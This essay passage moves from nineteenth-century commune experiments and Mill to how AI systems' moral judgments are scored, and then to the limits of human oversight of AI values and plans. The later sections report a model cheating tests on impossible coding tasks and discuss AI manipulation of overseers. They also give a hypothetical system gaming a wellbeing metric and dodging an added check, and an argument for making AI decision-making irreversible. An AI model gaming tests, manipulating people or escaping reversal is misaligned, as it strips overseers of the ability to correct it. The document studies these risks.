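Planned communities look more like deliberate experiments, because their founders usually say in advance what they expect. The Welsh industrialist Robert Owen ran the cotton-mill village of New Lanark in Scotland, where he gave his workers better housing and schooling than usual. Schliesser notes that Owen presented the village as an experiment on his principles, which he declared valid for "all times, persons, and circumstances". New Lanark was very profitable. But Owen didn't publish his methods or data, and the villagers' approval would have been weak evidence, since he had them taught his principles from early childhood.

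In 1825 Owen bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, to try communal living on a larger scale. Hundreds of people joined, but the community had broken up by 1827. Owen's son blamed its odd mixture of people. Josiah Warren, another member, thought it had left too little room for individuality. With only one trial, nobody could tell whether it failed because of Owen's principles or because of its members.

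The previous owners of the town were the Harmony Society, a celibate German religious community that lasted for a century. Religious communes in nineteenth-century America tended to outlast secular ones. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39 percent of religious communes were still going after 20 years, compared with 6 percent of secular ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then studied the rules of 83 communes to test one explanation for this, that costly rituals and taboos, such as giving up meat or contact with outsiders, deter people who would take from the group without contributing. Communes that demanded more of their members did last longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

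Religion may matter less to a commune's survival than the simple comparison suggests. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they adjusted for other factors. A commune's population, age and whether it owned its land did predict survival. Modern communes may differ from older ones, but Bader and colleagues point out that most earlier work had not made such adjustments.

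How long a commune lasts is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether life there was good. If members hand over their property when they join, a commune can last because they can't afford to leave. The Harmony Society eventually died out partly because its members had no children, which is not evidence of how well they lived. Some people who spent two years at New Harmony may have been glad they did. Sosis and Bressler's theory is that demanding communes last because their rules produce cooperation, but a group can cooperate very well even when its way of life makes most members miserable.

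### When experience changes the judge

Asking the members would be more informative, but people who join communes are unusual, and those who stay are even more so. Suppose 100 people start a commune, 70 of them are unhappy and leave within two years, and 27 of the remaining 30 say they are happy. A visitor would find 90 percent of the members happy, although the experiment had worked for only 27 percent of the people who tried it. Mill's test avoids this mistake because it also counts the people who left, who know both ways of life. But without a comparison group, it can't show how the founders' lives would have gone if they had never joined.

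In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raised a problem that a better sample would not solve. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they want. Before having a child, a person can't know what being a parent will be like for them. Afterwards, they judge both lives by a parent's preferences. Paul also imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and are delighted with the change. The friends know both lives and agree, so on Mill's test their preference should be decisive. But becoming a vampire might make anybody prefer being one, whether or not it is a better life.

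Comparing people who made the change in opposite directions would help. If former monks prefer ordinary life and new monks prefer the monastery, each group may just like whatever it has now. If both prefer the monastery, that is better evidence in its favour, at least for people like them. This check isn't available for experiments that nobody can undo, such as having a child.

Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk is also hard to meet. Children raised in communes did not choose to live there, and Mill never agreed to his father's experiment in educating him. After abolition in the British colonies, the government compensated the slave owners, while the former slaves had to work without pay.

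### Progress without a final standard

The political philosopher Ryan Muldoon defends experiments in living without requiring anyone to identify the best life. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living*, would base the justification of a political order on people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. Many philosophers instead think an order is justified if its citizens share reasons for accepting it. On Muldoon's view, a country that lets people start communes has a better claim to be justified than one that bans them, even if every commune fails. As Schliesser explains, Muldoon also expects experiments to reveal better rules for living together and to show why some existing arrangements work so well.

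Muldoon's argument is a good reason to permit experiments, but it doesn't establish what anyone should conclude from them. It also depends on people being able to take part. Someone with three children and no savings may have the legal right to join or leave a commune but be unable to do so.

Pragmatists such as Anderson think experiments can improve moral beliefs even without a list of right answers to compare them with. Experiments can do this partly by removing known biases. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, and we can know this without knowing who ought to win. Slaveholders judging slavery had a similar conflict of interest, and giving the freed people a say made it harder for that interest to decide the outcome.

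Removing one bias usually helps, but not always. Suppose self-interest lowers an official's estimate of a policy's harm by 2 points, and a vivid news story raises it by 1.5 points. The estimate is then 0.5 points too low. Correcting only for self-interest would make it 1.5 points too high.

Pragmatists also need a moral premise to call something a bias, as Singer and Greene did when they dismissed physical contact as irrelevant. For slavery, they need only the modest premise that profiting from a practice is no evidence that the practice is right. Most slaveholders would probably have accepted this about other people's profits.

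## What AI systems' moral judgments are scored against

Moral questions have no agreed list of right answers, as arithmetic does, so researchers have judged language models' moral answers by the verdicts of crowds, the coherence of a model's own answers, experts' marking criteria and written principles. These standards mostly come from people, who can be wrong. If a model's moral judgment were better than its graders', they might mark some of its best answers as mistakes.

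### Crowd labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering commonsense morality, justice, duties, virtues and wellbeing. For the commonsense part, online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short stories in which the narrator either does something clearly wrong or does not. Five other workers labelled each story, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. The researchers took longer stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement.

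The table shows how a four-out-of-five rule works if the five workers are a random sample of the public.

| Share of the public who think the act is wrong | Chance that the story stays in |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 95% | 98% |

The rule removes many stories that divide people, but a story that splits them evenly still has a 38 percent chance of staying in, and its label is then random. The rule does almost nothing about biases that most people share. If 95 percent of people in a slaveholding society approved of slavery, nearly every story about it would pass with the label "not wrong".

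The researchers also avoided divisive topics, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political posts. This suited their aim of testing basic moral knowledge, but it removed the questions on which people most need advice. When workers in India relabelled the short stories, their majority verdicts matched the existing labels 93.9 percent of the time, so the labels don't just reflect local custom. The researchers kept about 1,000 posts that had split the voters to test separately whether models could recognize controversy. Given one of these posts and one clear case, the best model picked out the controversial one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

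The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger, with 1.7 million crowd judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it from four existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS, and kept the original labels (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They used it to train a model called Delphi, which labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as fine, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Delphi matched the crowd on 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a leading general model at the time. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting people's moral judgments, and acknowledge that it is biased and inconsistent.

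A high score on either dataset shows that a model can predict what most of the labellers would say, usually about an easy case. This matters because a model that can't do so will often offend or harm people without warning. But if the majority is wrong about three questions in every 100, a model with perfect moral judgment would score 97, and so would a model that shared the majority's three errors and added three of its own. A model that copied the majority would score 100. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting people's moral judgments with reproducing their mathematical errors, which would not make a system good at mathematics.

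### Coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a way to get labels without asking people. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It searches for labels that predict one another and do not conflict:

1. Give a few questions random labels.
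2. Choose a question, which may already have a label, and have the model propose a label in light of all the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Occasionally keep one that lowers the score, so that the search does not get stuck on a bad early guess.
5. Repeat, and then train the model on the labels it has produced.

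The score has the form

score = a × Σ log P(labelᵢ | questionᵢ, all other labelled questions) − contradictions

where a sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model has labelled several stories about theft "wrong" and gives a new one a 90 percent chance of being wrong too. The label "wrong" then contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, to the sum, while "not wrong" contributes log 0.1, or −2.30. The search will normally choose "wrong".

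*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can work. They favour the set of answers to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability, so they draw on everything the model learned in pretraining. Most of that came from human writing, which contains people's moral errors as well as their insights.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried ICM on moral questions with four fairly small models. On a sample from the Norm Bank, all four reached at least 81 percent accuracy and did better than the chatbot versions of the same models. Training a model on its own ICM labels worked about as well as training it on human labels. On ETHICS the gains varied widely:

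| Model and part of ETHICS | Accuracy when simply asked | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, utilitarianism | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, utilitarianism | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, utilitarianism | 76% | 82% |

In the utilitarian questions, a model only has to pick the more pleasant of two situations, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. In one question, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles throughout or gets tired enough to nap without whining. A model that picks the nap has not necessarily reasoned badly.

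People supplied no labels for the search, but "accuracy" here still means agreement with the crowd's labels. The experiment shows that the moral views that are most coherent according to these models are close to those of the labellers. It doesn't show that either set of views is right. The two benchmarks also overlap, because the Norm Bank contains part of ETHICS.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran one test with a different answer key. They adapted a benchmark from the Delphi project, which combines rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and checked whether models affirmed each right for each group. The error rate was 12.0 percent for the pretrained models, 9.9 percent for the chatbots and 4.1 percent with ICM. But some of these "errors" may be accurate descriptions of the world. For example, a model seems to lose a point for bias if it agrees that people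 from North Korea "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". All the models made fewer errors when the statements said what rights people should have.

If researchers scored models on coherence alone, a model wiser than its graders would not lose points for disagreeing with them. But a model with consistently bad values could score equally well, just as people can reach reflective equilibrium from bad starting judgments. Comparing the model's labels with a crowd's judgments would catch many bad models, but it would also count the wiser model's disagreements as errors.

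### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems' reasoning as well as their answers on 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 if a good response should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if it should not. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and a language model marks which ones a response meets.

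One study scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. They satisfied between 50 and 54 percent of the criteria for spotting what matters, reasoning clearly and being helpful. The criteria about harmful advice are easier to satisfy because a model can often avoid giving bad advice by giving little advice. Scores barely correlated with results on popular mathematics and coding tests.

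To check whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The similar averages are reassuring about the criteria, but they also show that an argument experts consider good can score far below the maximum.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark made models look worse than they were. They gave models the experts' task of writing criteria. Lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the experts had included and raised many points the experts had missed. The researchers also compared each of 11 models with the experts on 100 dilemmas and counted, in total, 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only the experts made.

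These results are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they first appear. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered 85.7 percent of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so producing a thorough checklist may not require much skill. In addition, most of the models' numerical advantage came from points about framing and practical advice. The experts made slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits than the models did (917 to 878).

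Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' criteria were too narrow under the benchmark's own instruction that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3, but this result calls for caution because two of those models did the rewriting and reviewing. The new criteria also hardly distinguish between models, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small one, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Neither set of scores now looks like good evidence of how well models reason.

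A high score on MoReBench shows that a model raises the considerations experts expect and connects them in ways the experts approve of. Because the criteria allow different conclusions, a model could disagree with the experts' verdict and still do well. But it gets no credit for an important consideration that none of the experts thought of. Zhu and Lazar say that without human scores on the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 percent is worse than, equal to or better than human performance.

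### Same verdict, different reasons

A model can also agree with people's verdicts for reasons they would not give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 items from ETHICS and, for many of them, chose the moral principles behind their verdicts, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Three leading models matched the human majority's verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. The researchers measured agreement about principles by dividing the number that both judges chose by the number that at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 1/3.

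In the commonsense part, the average overlap between people and models was 0.35, compared with 0.42 between one person and another. Much of the divergence between people and models is therefore of a kind also found among people. The leading models overlapped far more with one another, at 0.69. Asking three models for their reasons is therefore a poor substitute for asking three independent people, because the models may share a bias.

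Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature. They had a language model sort answers from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. It put 86 percent of the answers in the top two stages, where only about 20 percent of people's answers usually fall. But a model that reasoned better than most people would presumably also appeal to principles more often, so this result could reflect either better reasoning or rhetoric. Some models also chose actions that didn't match their lofty justifications, which is better evidence of empty rhetoric.

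### Testing what changes a model's mind

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), reviewed 69 papers on evaluating models' moral abilities and found that most compared models' answers with a supposed ground truth, even though people disagree about morality. They propose instead judging whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent.

Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* with a similar aim. They want to test moral competence, which means giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter morally. As UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of one co-author's university, explains, they recommend several changes to current tests:

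- Write new questions that models can't have seen in training, designed so that guessing what the questioner wants to hear does not work.
- Ask the same question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to a multiple-choice question and an open one.
- Change details that matter morally and details that don't, and see which ones change the answer.
- Develop separate tests for different cultures.

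Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he is going. A competent model should judge the lie less harshly if he is planning her surprise party, but its judgment should stay the same if he tells the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Testers can check this without knowing exactly how wrong the original lie was, just as researchers can detect order effects in people's moral intuitions without knowing the right answer.

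Testers need to know which details matter. The day of the week is clearly irrelevant, but testers in a slaveholding society might have listed a person's race as relevant and failed a model that correctly ignored it. A high score shows that a model responds to what its testers consider relevant and is not easily swayed by wording. It would show better judgment than the testers' own only where they agreed on what was relevant but applied that standard less consistently than the model did.

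### Written principles

A company can also write down the principles it wants a model to follow and have people or other models grade answers against them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution for this kind of use. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the company's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for reducing people's varied moral views and disagreements to a short principle, label or score. Compression makes large-scale grading possible, but principles like "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different people. The grader then has to decide which principle takes priority, and the score partly reflects that decision.

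A high score shows that the model acts as the principles' writers intended, or as the grader understands those principles. Whether a model with better judgment could show it depends on how much disagreement the writers allow. According to the same study, Anthropic's texts allow Claude to disagree open-mindedly and to refuse harmful requests, but count some other disagreement as misalignment.

Principles could also describe how a model should think instead of what it should conclude. For example, it might treat moral questions like open empirical ones and moral intuitions as data. Graders could then reward it for considering rival views fairly and for changing its mind in response to good arguments. Suppose such a model concluded that people owe far more to animals than almost anyone believes. Graders could check its facts and whether it had ignored contrary intuitions or contradicted itself.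 If it passed, they would still have to decide whether it had noticed something they had missed or had started from a wrong intuition.

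## How much of an AI system's values and plans people could check

The less of an AI system's work people can test, the more they have to rely on their own judgment to grade it. In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguished research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from "conceptual research", which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. The theory of relativity took a great deal of conceptual thinking, but it counts as the first kind because astronomers could test its predictions.

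An AI system's plan would contain claims of both kinds.

| Part of the plan | What people can check by observation or proof | What they can only think and argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The effect of cash payments on employment after two years | Effects on people born in a hundred years |
| Outcome weights | How much an extra pound does for a poor household | Whether every household's wellbeing counts equally |
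| Final values | Whether a judgment rests on a false belief or contradicts another | Whether free time is worth having for its own sake |

Forecasts are the easiest part to check, and researchers have already scored language models' forecasts of treatment effects. Final values are the hardest to check because, although a computer could confirm that a verdict follows from its premises, people would still have to judge the premise that contains the "ought".

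Carlsmith suspects that ethics is hard even by the standards of conceptual research, because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case. Someone asking whether scientists may experiment on pigs might want an answer that extends human moral practice in a recognizably human way, but be unable to describe that way. An AI system would then have to learn human habits of reflection, which it would not necessarily discover through intelligence alone.

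### Convincing but wrong

AI developers use AI systems to help with alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. Under one leading plan, each generation of systems would do more of the research needed to judge whether the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce safety assessments that are compelling but catastrophically wrong, even if no system tries to sabotage the work.

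Their argument concerns fuzzy tasks, which have no clear, agreed test of success. Some are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, for example, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. On others, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak, harmless model shows about a powerful one, human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging final values looks at least as hard.

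An assessment can also go wrong when every piece of evidence in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new system is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will reach odds of 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1 percent chance of danger. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the papers show nothing if it is, the chance of danger is

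(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 0.1%) ≈ 10%

These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example in which ten papers share a hidden assumption. Ten AI-written appraisals of a policy would have the same weakness if they all assumed that life satisfaction is what matters.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI systems to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves only the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, and produce more work than reviewers have time to read. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier in 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. The testers could catch this easily because they knew the tasks couldn't be done honestly. Reviewers wouldn't have that kind of knowledge when checking a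 subtle argument about what people owe to future generations.

Most sciences recover from bad judgment because later results expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI developers might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after they had released a dangerous system.

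Carlsmith thinks many philosophical mistakes would be less serious than this. The worst things an AI system could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize as wrong. People also often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and a well-behaved system could ask people when it was unsure. But Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced systems will be in a position to manipulate the people they work with, and it can be hard to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Human oversight is a weak safeguard because people may not realize a system has manipulated them.

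### Philosophical competence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has long worried that AI systems will be bad at philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody was working on the problem. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organization, Dai discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

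There is good reason to expect AI systems' value judgments to lag behind their technical skills. During training, a developer can automatically run a program or check a proof and reward the system for getting it right, but no such test exists for a theory of what makes a life go well. People could end up with systems that can carry out enormous plans but are no better than their makers at judging which plans are worthwhile.

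One commenter on Dai's post said that people reason badly about abstract matters without regular feedback from reality, and that building a company would teach them more philosophy than thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had ever done it successfully. The commenter said that acting in the world had clarified even their own values. Mill would have agreed that people can learn this way, but founding a company is more likely to teach someone what they want than to teach them their obligations to people who will never deal with the company.

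The lag may be small. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. He argues that people acquired some philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, although evolution did not select for it, and that AI systems could do the same. This comparison assumes that human philosophy is fairly reliable, which Sharon Street's evolutionary argument gives some reason to doubt. Carlsmith also expects advanced systems to be capable of good philosophy eventually, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in ways that people would endorse.

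### Feedback that comes too late

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, explains that feedback often becomes more dangerous as it becomes more direct. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may mislead. Giving it to patients is a much better test, but a patient may die. Developers who want an AI system to make money by trading can start with imaginary trades and move on to real ones, because they can survive some losses. But if they release a superhuman system with bad values, they can't correct it after the catastrophe it causes.

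A plan to let an AI system set a city's budget could also proceed in steps. The system might begin with a simulated budget, then set one department's budget for a year, then the whole city's, and finally receive the power permanently by law. Each step tests the plan better than the one before and is harder to undo. Before the last step, officials mainly need to know how the system will behave once they can't overrule it, and the early steps can't show this.

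How serious this is depends partly on how AI systems improve. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learned from one will mostly apply to the next. But if abilities jump, a long record of good behaviour may be weak evidence of how a new system will act when it has options its predecessors never had. Some plans also can't be tested on a small scale, such as an agreement to permanently divide up the resources of space.

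### Optimizing a wellbeing score

A measure can fail even when feedback is quick and safe. Suppose a government asks an AI system for the plan that will produce the most WELLBYs, the life-satisfaction points that British officials use to appraise policies. A plan's score is

S = W + E

where W is the real improvement in people's lives and E is any other change in their answers. The score could rise without W rising at all:

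1. The system considers thousands of plans, including many that no official would think of.
2. Most of the plans that raise the score do so by improving lives, for instance by treating depression. A few mainly change the answers. One is a publicity campaign to convince people that an ordinary life deserves an 8 out of 10.
3. A randomized trial finds that the campaign has a large effect, because people who see it do give higher answers. The lottery can't separate W from E, since the campaign changes E only in the treatment group.
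4. The system recommends the campaign over the depression clinics because it produces more points per pound.
5. Officials become suspicious and add a check, such as asking people to rate their lives of five years ago on today's scale. The system then looks for a plan that raises the score and passes the check.

Nobody in this example lies, and the system does exactly what the officials asked.

The same survey might work well for comparing ordinary policies. Officials usually choose among a few plans that somebody designed for another purpose, such as finding people jobs, so there is no particular reason to expect a large E. Suppose one possible plan in 500 is a trick that raises people's answers by a full point without improving their lives, and no other plan raises them by more than half a point. An official who scores ten plans picked at random has a 2 percent chance of including a trick.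 A system that scores 1,000 has an 86 percent chance, and a trick will get the highest score whenever the list includes one. The survey is just as accurate for any given plan, but the wider search is much more likely to find the plans on which it fails.

Such measures may still be useful because, as Carlsmith points out, a concept has to withstand only as much optimization as a system applies to it. A system that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour, rather than trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to end up in strange cases where its idea of honesty differs from ours. Officials could use life satisfaction in a similar way. They could draw up a short list of plans for other reasons and reject any that would make people less satisfied, without looking for the plan that scores highest. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a system barred from one bad option may take the nearest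 one that the rule does not cover.

An AI system trained hard enough on a moral benchmark, or on scores from a panel of philosophers, might learn which arguments impress human graders instead of which are sound.

### Judging by stages

Bentham's Bulldog hopes to get around the limits of human graders with what he calls an escalating ladder. People can often recognize better philosophy than they could write, so philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

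The plan assumes that at every stage the judge can recognize work that is better than its own. This is plausible in chess, where a weak player can identify a stronger one by losing to them. In mathematics, someone who could not have found a proof can often check each step. Philosophers can check the logic of an argument in the same way, but many of their disputes are about the premises. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best possible follower of Kant might reason just as well as the best possible utilitarian, in which case better reasoning would not decide between their views.

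A bias could also survive every stage. Suppose the graders at the first stage find it slightly absurd that insects might matter morally, and give lower marks to arguments that take the idea seriously. The systems they produce will tend to share this reaction and pass it on when they grade their successors. Graders would need to tell whether a conclusion seems strange because the reasoning went wrong or because their own views are wrong. In a conversation that Forethought published, its researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that systems can evaluate one another in this way as well as the plan requires. He and Adelstein also discussed the risk of locking in mediocre values by selecting against weird conclusions.

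### Rules of reasoning with a track record

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed relying on methods instead of judges. Developers can already train AI systems to follow written rules. Some of these rules could cover good reasoning, such as committing to a hypothesis before seeing the data, or asking whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political party.

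Researchers would find out which rules produce the most accurate answers to questions that have known answers. They would keep the rules few and simple, so that nobody could hide the desired conclusions in them. They would also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until the system could no longer do so. They would then apply the same rules to questions whose answers nobody can check.

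Shulman's evidence that rules can make this much difference comes from scientific publishing. Perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals produce the same result when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept studies before the results are in, so authors have less reason to search their data for something striking. Shulman says these studies' results hold up about as often as they should. The rule improved the findings even though the people who wrote it didn't know which findings were right.

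This proposal would help with many moral disputes because they often rest on factual claims. For example, people who wanted to keep women out of the professions falsely predicted that admitting them would harm society. A system with a good record on similar predictions could have given people a reason to doubt this one.

But the proposal assumes that whatever makes a method reliable on checkable questions also makes it reliable on uncheckable ones, which may not be true of final values. Two systems could follow the same rules and forecast inflation, wars and drug trials equally well, even if one started from the judgment that everyone's suffering matters equally and the other from the judgment that foreigners' suffering matters less. Neither judgment would affect the forecasts, so people couldn't tell from the systems' records which one to trust.

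Bentham's Bulldog considers Shulman's idea perhaps the most promising, but he raises much the same objection, that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He answers his own objection by saying that a superintelligent system would probably not have common human biases, such as failing to respond to the size of a problem. Tests on checkable questions could reveal that bias, because it also distorts factual estimates. But they would not reveal a system's preference for its own group if it knew all the facts about other groups.

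### Agreement between systems

Bentham's Bulldog would also compare the answers of different systems and trust them most where they agree. This assumes that the systems don't share errors. Today's systems learned from much the same human writing, and the leading models in the study of moral principles agreed with one another about their reasons far more than people did. Bowkis and colleagues add that systems trained in similar ways can inherit the same flaws.

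Agreement between AI systems is better evidence when it goes against the interests of the people who built them. Shulman gives the example of Grok, which Elon Musk's company built and which conservatives may trust more than its competitors. If Grok told conservatives something they did not want to hear, and ChatGPT told progressives the same unwelcome thing, both groups would have more reason to believe it. Comparing rival systems protects against biases that differ between companies, but not against a bias that helps all of them, such as a view of AI regulation that suits the whole industry.

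### Decomposition and debate

Other researchers want to make hard questions easier for human judges. In decomposition, an AI system breaks a question into smaller ones that people can answer, then combines the answers. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a disagreement small enough for a judge to settle. Both methods assume that the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original.

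Some of the questions behind a policy plan can be checked against evidence. For example, whether a county should pay a guaranteed income can be split into two questions: how much the payments reduce work, which a trial can estimate, and whether the free time is worth the lost earnings. Separating out the second question is useful but doesn't make it easier to answer. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety research, where somebody still has to decide how relevant each experiment is. They add that existing methods for splitting up questions have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

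Judges also have their own biases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on subjects such as medicine and contract law. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the language model helping them was usually, but not always, right.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People on their own | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
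| The model on its own | 75% |

The participants would have done slightly better by accepting everything the model told them. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. The arguments made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

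Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, and they did not test a full debate. But they did discover that the judges were making things worse, which they could do only because every question had a known answer. If people judged debates about final values, nobody could calculate either percentage.

Judges can also go wrong when everything they hear is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often accepted unsupported conclusions from selected true statements. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent even with majority votes or a reviewing judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a debater's claims are honest and the verdict is correct, the debater can choose what else the judge learns.

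This matters a great deal for outcome weights, because people often form them in response to examples. In a debate about guaranteed income, even if both systems cited only accurate findings from the OpenResearch trial, a judge who heard mostly about lost earnings might come to value free time less than one who heard mostly about single parents and their children.

### Who is entitled to decide

Even if an AI system knew which plan was best, that alone would not entitle the system, or the company that made it, to carry the plan out. A doctor may be right that a patient needs an operation, but must still ask for consent. Similarly, if a company used its AI system to work out the fairest bus routes and imposed them without asking the city, residents could reasonably object, even if they liked the routes.

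Carlsmith thinks people should set the goals, at least for now, and developers should focus on systems that follow instructions and help society make its own decisions. He contrasts these with a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to revise its own values without limit and then pursue whatever values resulted. People would have to be extremely confident in a sovereign AI before letting it begin, whereas with systems that follow instructions they need to get only the next few steps right.

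Carlsmith does not try to settle whose instructions the systems should follow. He compares this to the question of whose way of doing philosophy they should learn, which he also leaves open. An obedient system controlled by one president or company could be more dangerous than a disobedient one.

Some proposals would therefore divide control over building these systems among several parties. Shulman notes that if people asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and its answer suited OpenAI, they would have good reason to doubt it. He thinks each political faction needs people it trusts among those who train and audit the systems. The philosopher Will MacAskill, according to a summary of an interview by Wiblin, argues that an AI system would be less likely to be entirely loyal to one head of state if several countries wrote its constitution together. These arrangements would make a system's values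 more acceptable to the parties involved, but the parties could still agree on something unjust to people who had no say, such as future generations.

Adelstein would delegate much more. He told Moorhouse that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe. In his essay he gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if people can't, he thinks AI systems would probably come closer to the right answers than people do.

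Being more accurate does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, but some of the ideas he discussed with Moorhouse concern legitimacy. Voters could elect AI representatives, which would give those systems the same authority as other elected politicians. Or, if digital minds come to outnumber people and deserve political rights, democratic principles might require people to accept being outvoted. The second argument depends on whether such minds deserve rights, which is a value question that people would struggle to check. Anyone defending it would also have to answer the worry that a company could win elections by copying its own system.

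They also discussed whether people should be able to take control back. Adelstein's concern about human judgment suggests a reason to make the transfer permanent, since people might revoke it for selfish reasons as soon as the systems asked them to give something up. But as long as people can reverse the transfer, they can respond to mistakes they failed to find in advance. They could fully test a permanent transfer only by carrying it out, and they could not undo it if it failed.
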